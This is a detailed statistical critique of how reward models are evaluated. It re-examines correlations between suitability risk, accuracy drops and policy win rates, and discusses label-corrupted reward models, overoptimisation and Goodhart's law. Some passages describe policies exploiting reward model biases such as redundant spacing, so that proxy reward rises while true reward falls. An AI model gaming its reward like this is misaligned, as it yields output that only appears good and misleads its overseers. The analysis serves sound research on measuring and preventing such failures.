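Some of the published figures need checking. For four of the five prompt changes, Qwen3-8B has the same effect size on RM-Bench as on RewardBench, to three decimals. That is very unlikely for two different sets of pairs, so it is probably a copying error. The same model's effect size of 0.109 under synonyms is starred as significant, but with 129 pairs it would give a t of 1.24, which is too low. These errors would not change the overall pattern across 26 models, but they would matter more in a small sample.

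### How closely confidence and accuracy agree

Suitability risk and accuracy change often rank reward models differently. Zang and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the two across 26 models for each combination of ten perturbations and five subsets. The 50 correlations range from −0.502, for longer responses in math, to 0.673, for typos in safety prompts where the better response answers the prompt. Many are close to zero.

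Zang and colleagues describe these numbers inconsistently, as correlations between effect sizes and accuracy improvements in the text, but between p-values and accuracy improvements in the table's caption. A large effect size is bad, while a large p-value means there is little evidence of a problem. A positive correlation would therefore mean that Reward Auditor's measure disagrees with the accuracy improvements if the numbers are based on effect sizes, and agrees with them if they are based on p-values.

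The caption seems more likely to be right. Of the 50 correlations, 31 are positive. With 26 models, a correlation is significant at the 0.05 level if it is beyond about ±0.39. Nine correlations are significant, and eight of those are positive. It would also be strange if reward models that lose more confidence tended to lose less accuracy, since both changes come from the same margins. If the caption is right, the two measures agree only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.10.

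Noise may explain part of this weakness. Perturbations hardly affected most reward models in math and code, so the models' rankings there may mainly reflect random variation in which pairs flipped. The chat subset has 129 prompts, so if each contributes one pair, one flipped pair changes accuracy by almost 0.8 percentage points.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether accuracy change could separate the reward models with significant falls from the rest. They measured this with AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The scores ranged from 0.152 to 1.000. The perfect score was for synonyms in code, where only one of the 26 reward models had a significant fall, so it means only that this model had the most extreme accuracy change.

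### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The effect size depends on how consistent the falls in confidence are as well as how large they are. Suppose one perturbation lowers confidence by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another lowers it by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their effect sizes are 1.0 and 0.4, so the first has the higher suitability risk, although its average fall is 20 times smaller. With 129 pairs, the t statistics would be 11.4 and 4.5, so both would normally get three stars despite their different effect sizes.

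The tolerance margin doesn't solve this problem either. With m = 0.1, a mean fall of 0.01 is well within tolerance under the definition of suitability, but the same reward model fails the decision rule because its effect size of 1.0 is greater than 0.1.

In the second worked example, every margin moves from 0.05 to −0.05, so every fall in confidence is 0.025, the standard deviation of the falls is zero, and the effect size is undefined. If the falls varied slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size would be 5, compared with 1.76 in the first example. The raw fall in confidence and the suitability risk can therefore rank two perturbations in opposite orders.

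The division is defensible because Zang and colleagues want to detect systematic weaknesses, and a fall that appears on nearly every pair is more systematic than one that comes from a few pairs. But the size of the change in reward should also matter for predicting a policy's quality. Publishing the mean fall beside each effect size would let developers judge both.

### Differences in reward scale

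The sigmoid function converts a margin of 1.0 to the same confidence for every reward model. But reward models differ in how widely they spread their scores, which can result from how developers trained them. For models trained with DPO, for example, the score includes a multiplier that the developer chooses. For language models that name the better response, Zang and colleagues instead use the probabilities of the two possible verdicts.

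The next table shows the first worked example with every score divided or multiplied by ten. Every ranking stays the same.

| Scores multiplied by | Original mean confidence | Perturbed mean confidence | Mean fall | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 1.15 |

The mean fall in confidence varies by a factor of eight, but the effect size varies much less, which is an advantage of dividing by the standard deviation. When margins are small, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so changing the scale affects the mean and the standard deviation almost equally. When margins are large, the curve flattens, and confidence can stay near 1 even if the margin falls a lot.

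Multiplying both the rewards and the KL penalty's strength, τ, by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Two reward models that differ only in scale could therefore lead to the same policy after a developer has tuned τ, yet have different suitability risks.

Researchers can partly correct for scale by fitting confidence to observed accuracy. *WildReward* (2026) does this with the formula σ(a × margin + b), choosing a and b on half of the test data. On the other half, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error, was below 3%. Reward Auditor defines confidence without this fitting step, which is equivalent to setting a = 1 and b = 0 for every reward model.

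Calibration differs a lot between models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on RewardBench ranging from 5.18% to 26.72% across three models. Those figures are for probabilities of broad quality levels, not the sigmoid of a margin, but they show that it is unsafe to assume a given confidence means the same thing in every model.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in *Calibrated Preference Learning* using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to four responses. Better calibrated reward models from RewardBench 2 also tended to be more accurate. The relationship was weakest for math and for following precise instructions, where a small mistake can make the whole response wrong. The correlation was strong but imperfect, so confidence may contain useful information that accuracy lacks. Thies and colleagues leave the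 effect of poor calibration on language model training to future work.

### Do the perturbations preserve the strength of the preference?

A test of ranking accuracy only requires the reward model to keep scoring the better response higher when the input is perturbed. A test of confidence is stricter because it also counts any reduction in the margin between the two scores as a weakness.

Translation shows why this condition is demanding. In one of Zang and colleagues' examples, an English response about the longest English word is faithfully translated into Chinese. If the user wrote in English and can't read Chinese, neither response in a translated pair is much use to them. The more accurate one is still better, but a sensible judge might prefer it less strongly. Lower confidence could be the right reaction, and translation is the perturbation with the most significant falls in confidence.

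Zang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their changes to responses preserve meaning. They describe the changes as stylistic and equivalent in meaning, and they interpret the falls in confidence as evidence that reward models rely too much on wording. But they also say that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core" of the response. If so, some of the falls reflect real changes in content. Their examples include a synonym replacement that removes a factual error and an expansion that introduces one.

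Expanding both responses may also narrow the real difference in quality between them. Longer responses caused significant falls for only 4 reward models on RM-Bench's chat subset but for 20 on RewardBench's. Zang and colleagues take such differences as a sign that RewardBench is better at exposing weaknesses. But Liu, Yao and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks often pair a response from a strong language model with one from a weaker model. If one language model then rewrites both in more detail, it may improve the weaker response more. RM-Bench avoids much of this because the same model usually wrote both responses. The larger falls on RewardBench could therefore partly reflect correct judgments that the paired responses have become more alike.

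Changing both responses in the same way can also hide a weakness that a policy could exploit. Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 to the score of any response with extra spaces. If a perturbation puts extra spaces in both responses, both scores rise by 1.0, so the margin, confidence and ranking stay the same. The suitability risk and accuracy drop are both zero, but a policy in training could still raise its reward by writing extra spaces.

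*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* documents a bias of this kind. It used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that Skywork-V2-8B often wrongly favors responses with redundant spacing or invented content. Zang and colleagues' audit includes two 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 models, but it adds extra spaces only to prompts. On the chat subset, neither model had a significant fall under that change.

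## What a correlation across ten reward models can establish

Zang and colleagues trained two policies with each of ten reward models, one on clean data and one in a perturbed environment, and recorded the second policy's win rate against the first. They then correlated two measures of the reward models with these win rates. The Spearman coefficient was −0.261 (p = 0.4671) for accuracy change and −0.881 for suitability risk. They conclude that suitability risk predicts policy results far better. These results are good evidence that suitability risk is related to this win rate, but they don't show that accuracy change is unrelated to it. The evidence that suitability risk is the better predictor is borderline.

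### How precise the two coefficients are

The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation r is the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). It stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the sampling error of z is roughly normal. For Spearman's coefficient, a common estimate of the standard error of z is √(1.06 / (n − 3)), which is 0.389 for ten models. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of z.

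| Step | Accuracy change | Suitability risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published coefficient | −0.261 | −0.881 |
| Transformed to z | −0.267 | −1.380 |
| z minus and plus 0.763 | −1.030 to 0.496 | −2.143 to −0.617 |
| Transformed back | −0.77 to 0.46 | −0.97 to −0.55 |

The interval for accuracy change includes zero, so the result is not significant. It also includes −0.77, which would be a strong correlation. The two intervals overlap between −0.77 and −0.55, so the data are compatible with accuracy change being a good predictor that performed poorly in this sample by chance.

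The interval for suitability risk is probably too narrow. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, note that the figure of 1.06 was meant only for coefficients below 0.8 in absolute value. They replace it with 1 + r²/2, which widens the suitability risk interval to [−0.98, −0.47] and barely changes the accuracy change interval. In their simulations with a true correlation of 0.9 and 20 observations, the older formula's intervals contained the true value 92.4% of the time and the new formula's 95.1%. They did not simulate samples as small as ten, so all these limits are approximate.

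A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the true correlation. The range for the correlation measured in a repeat experiment is wider, because the repeat would have its own sampling error. With ten new reward models from the same population, the measured correlation could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.87 and 0.67 for accuracy change, and between −0.99 and −0.14 for suitability risk.

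Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) tested this kind of generalisation on real data for automatic summary scores in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*. They split the summarisation systems and the input texts in half, calculated an interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. In three datasets, 95% intervals from the Fisher transformation contained it 72%, 87% and 85% of the time. About 83% is expected when the halves are of equal size, so the method did not fail badly. But a reader who took such an interval as a 95% forecast of the next study's correlation would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

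### What ten models can detect

With ten models, a Spearman coefficient must be at least about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant at the 0.05 level. For three values of the true correlation, the next table shows how often a ten-model experiment would reach significance and how many models it would need to do so 80% of the time. The table uses the same standard error as above.

| True correlation (size) | Chance of a significant result with ten models | Models needed for 80% |
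|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 31 |
| 0.7 | 61% | 15 |

The textbook formula for Pearson's coefficient gives slightly lower requirements, 85 models for a correlation of 0.3 and 29 for 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 would be useful to a developer choosing between reward models, but an experiment with ten models would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. The result for accuracy change is therefore weak evidence against the prediction. Low power also makes the correlations that do reach significance too large on average. If the true correlation is 0.5, only samples that give 0.65 or more will count as significant.

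Machine translation researchers have long worked with samples of this size. They validate automatic metrics for scoring translations by correlating them with human ratings across the systems entered in a yearly competition, typically 10 to 15 per language pair. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, calculated these correlations for small sets of neighbouring systems. For German to English, the widely used metric BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings across the four systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation across the top four was −1. The correlations became steadier as the sets grew.

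### Testing the difference between the coefficients

One coefficient is significant and the other is not, but that doesn't mean they differ significantly. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, warn translation researchers against this inference. Comparing the two confidence intervals doesn't settle whether the coefficients differ either, because both come from the same ten reward models and the same win rates. Chance variation in those win rates could raise or lower both coefficients together.

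Graham and Baldwin recommend Williams's test, which allows for the shared outcome. Write r₁ and r₂ for the correlations of the two predictors with the outcome and r₁₂ for the correlation between the predictors. Then

t = (r₁ − r₂) √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³/4)

where K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂, and t has n − 3 degrees of freedom. Both published coefficients are negative, so one can drop the minus signs and use r₁ = 0.881 and r₂ = 0.261.

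If the two predictors are uncorrelated (r₁₂ = 0), K is 0.156. The numerator is 0.62 × √9, or 1.86, and the denominator is √(0.400 + 0.326), or 0.852. This gives a t of 2.18 on 7 degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of 0.07. If the predictors correlate at 0.3, t rises to 2.66 and the p-value falls to 0.03.

The conclusion therefore depends on how closely suitability risk and accuracy change agree among the ten models. Zang and colleagues used the chat subset for this experiment. On that subset, the correlations between the two measures across all 26 audited models ranged from −0.24 to 0.48, depending on the perturbation, and their direction is uncertain.

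The sign of the accuracy predictor is uncertain too. The calculation above assumes that −0.261 refers to the accuracy drop, so that larger drops go with lower win rates, as predicted. But Zang and colleagues call the predictor "accuracy improvements" in the caption of the plot that shows these results. If that wording is correct, larger improvements went with lower win rates. The coefficient for the accuracy drop would then be +0.261, opposite in sign to the prediction, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.77.

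The next table gives Williams's test for both readings. Its first column is the correlation between suitability risk and the accuracy drop.

| Correlation between the predictors | t if −0.261 refers to the drop | p | t if −0.261 refers to the improvement | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.11 | 0.07 | 3.66 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 2.18 | 0.07 | 4.86 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 2.43 | 0.045 | 11.30 | < 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 2.66 | 0.03 | impossible | |

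The last entry is impossible because two predictors that are so closely correlated can't have such different correlations with the same outcome. On the second reading, the difference is clearly significant, but only because the two measures' correlations with the win rate have opposite signs. The sign doesn't matter if the question is which measure is more strongly related to the win rate. Graham and Baldwin take absolute values for this reason when they compare metrics that count errors with metrics that measure quality. Doing the same here makes the difference borderline again.

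These p-values are rough. Williams's test was designed for Pearson's coefficient and normally distributed data, but here it is applied to ten ranks, which are not normally distributed. Deutsch and colleagues found in simulations that a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two metrics' scores, detected real differences more often than Williams's test. With ten reward models, there are only 1,024 ways to swap the two predictors' scores model by model, so a computer could try them all.

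Translation researchers often got borderline results when they began to run such tests. In Graham and Baldwin's analysis of the 2012 competition, only 34% of metrics significantly outperformed BLEU for a given language pair, and none did so for every pair. For Spanish to English, the metric with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four.

### A check on −0.881

Ten models with no tied ranks can't produce a Spearman coefficient of −0.881. With n = 10, the coefficient is 1 − S/165, where S, the sum of the squared rank differences, is always even. The closest possible values are −0.879 (S = 310) and −0.891 (S = 312).

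A single tie can explain the published value, because tied models share the average of their ranks, which makes −0.8815 possible. The other coefficient suggests that the tie is not in the win rates, although two policies could easily have the same win rate when a judge compares only 100 pairs of responses. Without ties, an S of 208 gives a coefficient of −0.2606 and a p-value of 0.4671, exactly as published, while the nearest coefficient with one tie in the win rates would give a p-value of 0.4657. If both coefficients use the same win rates, the tie must be between the suitability risks of two reward models.

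The coefficient might instead come from eight models. Eight untied models with an S of 158 give −0.88095, which also rounds to −0.881. The interval would then widen to between −0.98 and −0.33. The coefficient alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the finding of a negative relation would hold under any of them.

### Choosing the models by suitability risk

Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low suitability risk and five with high suitability risk, rather than sampling at random. Psychologists call this an extreme groups design.

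Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) show in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* that, for a fixed sample size, selecting cases with extreme values of the predictor makes a relation easier to detect. This matters when each reward model requires two training runs. But the selection also makes the correlation too large, because a correlation depends on how widely the predictor varies, and leaving out the middle values increases that spread. Preacher and colleagues therefore accept the design for finding out whether a relation exists, but not for estimating its strength. They also say it is inappropriate to compare such correlations with each other statistically.

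In this experiment, the selection favors one of the two predictors. It widens the range of suitability risk but does little to the range of accuracy change, unless the two are closely related. An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that across all reward models both measures correlate with the win rate at −0.5, that they are unrelated to each other, and that everything follows a normal distribution. Now take the five lowest and five highest of 26 models by suitability risk:

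- The variance of suitability risk among the selected models is about 2.2 times as large as in the full set.
- The expected correlation with the win rate becomes about −0.65 for suitability risk and −0.44 for accuracy change.
- The chance of a significant result becomes about 52% for suitability risk and 22% for accuracy change.

Two equally good predictors would therefore look unequal, and the one used for selection would be more than twice as likely to reach significance. The published gap between the coefficients is 0.62, much larger than the 0.21 in this example, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

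Researchers can partly undo the inflation with a formula that Karl Pearson published in 1903 to correct the opposite problem, samples with too narrow a range. Under the same assumptions, it reduces the correlation from −0.881 to about −0.78. Preacher and colleagues had not seen any recent study of extreme groups use it.

Much of the correlation could come from the contrast between the two groups. Suppose that every low-risk model has a better win rate than every high-risk model, but that suitability risk is unrelated to win rate within each group. In ranks, the group averages are 3 and 8, each 2.5 from the overall average of 5.5. The contrast alone contributes 10 × 2.5², or 62.5, to a sum that can reach at most 82.5. The coefficient therefore has an average magnitude of 62.5 / 82.5, or 0.76, across the possible orders within the groups, with a range from 0.52 to 1.

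If the two groups were perfectly separated and the measure had no predictive value within either group, chance would still produce a coefficient at least as strong as −0.881 roughly 7% to 10% of the time. The published coefficient is therefore compatible with a measure that only separates very good reward models from very bad ones.

Perfect separation of the groups in the predicted direction would still be evidence that suitability risk is related to the win rate, because it would occur in only 1 of 252 experiments if the two were unrelated. But developers rarely need help choosing between a very robust reward model and a very fragile one. They are more likely to compare several good candidates, and for that choice the relation within the low-risk group matters most.

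The same problem occurs with translation metrics. Mathur and colleagues examined 22 English-to-German translation systems, two of which were far worse than the rest. The metric YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two poor ones. For English to Russian, removing one system changed the metric's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. Spearman's coefficient is less sensitive to a single extreme value, but it can still be large when the data form two well-separated groups with no correlation within either group.

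With no models in the middle of the range, it is also hard to tell whether win rates fall steadily as suitability risk rises or stay level and then drop sharply beyond some threshold. Ten models from the two ends would look much the same in either case.

### Noise in the win rates

Zang and colleagues calculated each win rate from 100 randomly chosen prompts. If the true win rate is near 50%, the measured win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Two policies with true win rates of 50% and 52% would be ranked in the wrong order about 39% of the time, assuming independent errors. A rank correlation counts such a reversal the same as one between two policies that differ widely. Partly for this reason, the translation competition's organisers replaced Spearman's coefficient with Pearson's in 2014.

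Random error in the outcome pulls every correlation towards zero. If the true win rates have a standard deviation of d points across reward models and the error has a standard deviation of 5, the expected correlation is

true correlation × √(d² / (d² + 25))

A true correlation of −0.7 would appear as about −0.49 if d were 5 and −0.63 if d were 10. Even a perfect predictor would be expected to reach −0.881 only if d were at least 9.3 points, so either the true win rates differed a lot between the ten models or chance made the correlation look stronger.

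Randomness in training adds to the error from sampling prompts. Reinforcement learning involves random choices, such as which responses the policy generates, so two training runs with the same reward model and settings produce different policies. Zang and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so each win rate includes random variation from two runs, one for the clean policy and one for the perturbed one. If that variation has its own standard error of 5 points, the combined standard error rises to 7.1, and using more test prompts would not reduce the part that comes from training.

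The policies' responses and the judge's verdicts also vary from one attempt to the next. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) found that, for many common metrics, even five to ten responses per test item were too few to compare models with reliable significance tests.

### Noise in the accuracy drop

Errors in the win rates weaken both coefficients, while errors in a predictor weaken only that predictor's coefficient. The accuracy drop is likely to be the noisier predictor because it depends only on the few pairs whose ranking changes.

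Suppose a test uses 129 pairs, one for each prompt in RM-Bench's chat subset, and a perturbation makes 10 correct rankings wrong and 5 wrong rankings correct. The accuracy drop is 5/129, or 3.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about √15 / 129, or 3.0 points. If the true drops also have a standard deviation of 3 points across reward models, half of the variance in the measured drops is noise, and the expected correlation with any outcome shrinks to 71% of its true size. If the win rates are noisy too (d = 5), a true correlation of −0.7 would appear as −0.35.

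Subtraction makes this worse. The accuracies before and after a perturbation share a large component, the reward model's general ability to tell good responses from bad ones. Taking the difference removes that component but keeps the errors that the two measurements don't share. If both accuracies have the same reliability, meaning the share of their variance that is not error, and independent errors, the reliability of the difference is

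(reliability of each − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If original and perturbed accuracies correlate at 0.87 across reward models, as in reWordBench, and each has a reliability of 0.95, the accuracy drop would have a reliability of only 0.62. Both accuracies come from the same pairs, so some of the errors cancel and the actual reliability could be higher.

This problem affects suitability risk less because every pair contributes to it. Its standard error with 129 pairs is roughly 1/√129, or 0.09. Under translation, the effect sizes of the 26 audited models have a standard deviation of 0.21, so about 80% of their variance reflects real differences between models. Noise could therefore explain part of the gap between the two predictors. The accuracy drop might predict better on a test set with several thousand pairs, but suitability risk would still have a practical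 advantage on small test sets.

### A better design

A study testing the prediction would need at least 30 reward models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Comparing two predictors would take more models. If the predictors' true correlations with the outcome were 0.7 and 0.3, and their correlation with each other was 0.3, Williams's test would need roughly 40 models for 80% power. Enough reward models exist, but training policies on them takes a lot of compute. Researchers could reduce this by using best-of-n sampling or DPO for most of the models and PPO for some of them.

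The models should also be reasonably independent. Of the 26 that Zang and colleagues audited, 14 belong to four series (Skywork, GRM, InternLM2 and URM). Reward models from one series often share training data and methods, so ten related models provide less information than ten unrelated ones. All the intervals above assume independence and are too narrow if the models are related.

For a fixed number of training runs, using more reward models helps more than repeating runs with the same ones. Suppose there are 60 runs, each giving one win rate, the true correlation is 0.5, and true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the choice of prompts and the training run each add 5 points of error to a win rate. Sixty reward models with one win rate each would give 89% power, while 20 reward models with three win rates each, averaged, would give 52%. Some runs must still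 be repeated to estimate how much they vary, and three random seeds for a handful of the models would be enough for a rough estimate. Adding test prompts takes much less compute than adding training runs, and 1,000 prompts would reduce the standard error from the choice of prompts to 1.6 points.

Researchers should choose the reward models without looking at either predictor, or sample evenly across the range of both. If costs force them to use extreme groups, Preacher and colleagues recommend reporting raw regression weights instead of correlations. Here the weight would be the change in win rate, in points, for each point of accuracy drop, which doesn't grow just because the selected models are more spread out. The same analysis should include original and perturbed accuracy, since the drop is only useful if it adds predictive information to them.

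Researchers should decide how to calculate the predictor before training any policy. They could average the accuracy drops from ten perturbations, weight them, or use only the largest, and a researcher who tries several versions on ten models will probably find one that correlates well by chance. One safeguard is to make these choices on one set of reward models and calculate the correlation on another, preferably from different developers. The prompts used to audit the reward models should also be separate from those used to train the policies. Zang and colleagues used RM-Bench's chat data for both.

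Deutsch and colleagues computed their final confidence interval by resampling both the systems and the inputs. In their tests, these intervals contained the correlation in the other half of the data 82% to 98% of the time, compared with 58% to 70% when they resampled only the inputs. The equivalent here is to resample both reward models and test prompts. Resampling only the prompts would limit the result to the chosen reward models, while a developer wants to know whether it applies to new ones.

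## Reward models with deliberately corrupted labels: accuracy against policy regret

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary accuracy, measured without any perturbation, predicts policy performance. To control how the reward models differed, the researchers trained ten of their own on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 with best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with PPO. Because accuracy drops are calculated from accuracy, whatever limits accuracy as a predictor is likely to limit them too.

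### Ten reward models that take turns as the ground truth

Experiments on this scale need a substitute for human judges, so Wen and colleagues borrowed a method from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). One reward model serves as the ground truth, and the policy trains against a different one, the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same method, with a ground truth model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

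Wen and colleagues started all ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained them on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. They corrupted the data by flipping some labels, so that the worse response was marked as preferred. The paper gives only two of the ten flip rates, 0% and 15%. Labels flipped at a lower rate are also flipped at higher rates, so training sets with rates of 5% and 15%, for example, would disagree on 10% of the labels.

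Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground truth. The policy also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For best-of-n sampling, Wen and colleagues drew 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero, so the reward did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

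Policy regret is the true quality lost by optimising against the proxy instead of the ground truth. Its formal definition refers to the best possible policy at a given KL distance, which nobody can compute. Wen and colleagues therefore estimated it with a ratio they call the normalised drop ratio:

share of gain kept = (J(proxy policy) − J(starting policy)) / (J(ground truth policy) − J(starting policy))

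J is a policy's average reward according to the ground truth model. Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, a policy optimised against the ground truth averages 3.0, and one optimised against the proxy averages 2.2. The proxy policy gained 1.2 of a possible 2.0, so the ratio is 60%. Despite the name, a higher ratio means less regret, and a negative one means optimisation made the policy worse than it was at the start.

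### How well accuracy predicted the policy

| Measure of agreement | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Kendall's coefficient can be converted into how often the more accurate of two reward models led to the better policy. Ignoring ties, this happened about 83% of the time with best-of-n sampling and 73% of the time with PPO, compared with 50% expected by chance.

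The mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by always picking the most accurate of the nine proxies. The score is 1 if the policy trained on that proxy ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. Picking at random would average 0.31. The PPO result of 0.52 is about what the developer would get if the chosen policy ranked second every time.

Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, although many researchers would call a correlation of 0.75 strong. More importantly, they observed that reward models with similar accuracy produced policies that kept quite different shares of the gain. Under PPO, a Pearson correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation unexplained. Wen and colleagues think best-of-n sampling is more predictable than PPO because it stays closer to the starting policy.

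These coefficients are less precise than they would be with 90 independent combinations, because the combinations reuse the same ten reward models and, for PPO, the same ten policies. In the two cases where Wen and colleagues plotted the course of optimisation, all the proxies had accuracies of roughly 70% to 80%, and a wider range would probably have given higher correlations.

### How the test set changes the correlation

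Accuracy did not consistently predict best when the test responses came from the policy's starting model. Among four test sets that each used one model's responses, the set from the starting model gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.65) but the lowest for best-of-n sampling (0.64). The original RewardBench responses, which come from many models, gave 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for best-of-n sampling.

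The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by their ground truth reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted policy regret for best-of-n sampling when the pairs matched a middling response with a poor one, and for PPO when they matched a very good response with a middling one. Their explanation is that PPO optimizes further than best-of-n sampling, so its later responses rank near the top, where a reward model that can't order good responses gives little guidance.

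Adding responses to each prompt also strengthened the correlation with policy performance. Five responses form ten pairs, while two form only one. With five responses per prompt and a rank coefficient called ξ in place of accuracy, the Spearman correlation with the share of gain kept rose from 0.64 to 0.68 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.69 for PPO. The improvement persisted when the total number of responses stayed fixed. A thousand responses give 500 pairs when spread over 500 prompts, but 2,000 when spread over 200. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of simulated human comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n sampling, but the pattern for PPO was different.

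Expected calibration error did not correlate significantly with policy results. This is unsurprising for best-of-n sampling, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It is also not evidence against suitability risk, which doesn't measure calibration.

The choice of prompts had different effects under the two optimisers. With best-of-n sampling, accuracy on math pairs correlated at 0.61 with results on math prompts, while accuracy on pairs from the other four categories correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, the correlation for math pairs was just 0.15, and accuracy on safety pairs was the best predictor of results in four of the five categories, including math. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

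Their last test of prompts comes closest to an input perturbation. They had GPT-4o either paraphrase some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones from the same category, and left the policies' own prompts unchanged. Paraphrasing had little effect on the correlation between accuracy and policy regret under best-of-n sampling. Under PPO, the correlation weakened steadily as the share of paraphrased prompts grew. Accuracy on reworded prompts therefore predicted PPO results less well than accuracy on the originals, which is a reason for caution about substituting perturbed accuracy for original accuracy. But the rewording wasn't always faithful, because they instructed GPT-4o to turn safety-related prompts into new, safe ones, which can change what counts as a good answer.

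### Overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's proxy reward keeps rising while its true reward falls. Gao and colleagues measured it with proxies of different sizes. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Two reward models can therefore be equally useful for light optimisation and very different for heavy optimisation.

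Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, and Wen and colleagues build their account on the one called regressional Goodhart. This arises whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. For reward models, the simplest version is

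proxy reward = true reward + independent noise

The response with the highest proxy reward scores well partly because it is good and partly because of noise. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected true reward still rises with the proxy reward, but more slowly, so this kind of regressional Goodhart makes optimisation less efficient without making it harmful.

In this simple model, accuracy contains all the information one needs. The amount of noise determines how often the proxy ranks a pair correctly, and it also determines how much of the possible gain best-of-n sampling keeps. Wen and colleagues solved a closely related equation numerically, but the share of gain kept has an exact formula, with the angle in radians:

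share of gain kept = sin(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

| Accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

The real results included outliers that the noise model can't explain. There was hardly any overoptimisation when the reward model with no flipped labels was the ground truth, but when the ground truth was the one with 15% flipped labels, the true reward eventually declined for nearly every proxy. The proxies' accuracies were similar in both cases. Accuracy is also symmetric. If these two reward models agree on 75% of pairs, each is 75% accurate when the other is the ground truth, so accuracy can't capture a difference that depends on which of them is the ground truth.

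A decline means that the errors don't behave like normal noise. They may occasionally be enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and noise and shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. Optimisation may also lead to unusual responses where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, which *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart.

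Either way, it matters where the errors are as well as how many there are. In the following invented example, two reward models score five responses to one prompt.

| Response | True reward | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each model ranks six of the ten pairs correctly, so both have 60% accuracy. Model A ranks the best response first but places some poor responses above middling ones. Model B ranks the worst response first and the other four in the correct order. Best-of-five sampling gives a true reward of 5 with model A and 1 with model B, compared with an average of 3 from choosing at random.

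An error like model B's can have almost no effect on test accuracy. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates so much that any response containing it scores highest. The phrase appears in only about 0.2% of random test pairs. Best-of-16 sampling would select a response with the phrase on 1.6% of prompts, but best-of-1,280 sampling would select one on 72%. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics, where overall measures of a visual reward model concealed failures on the subset of cases that optimisation amplified.

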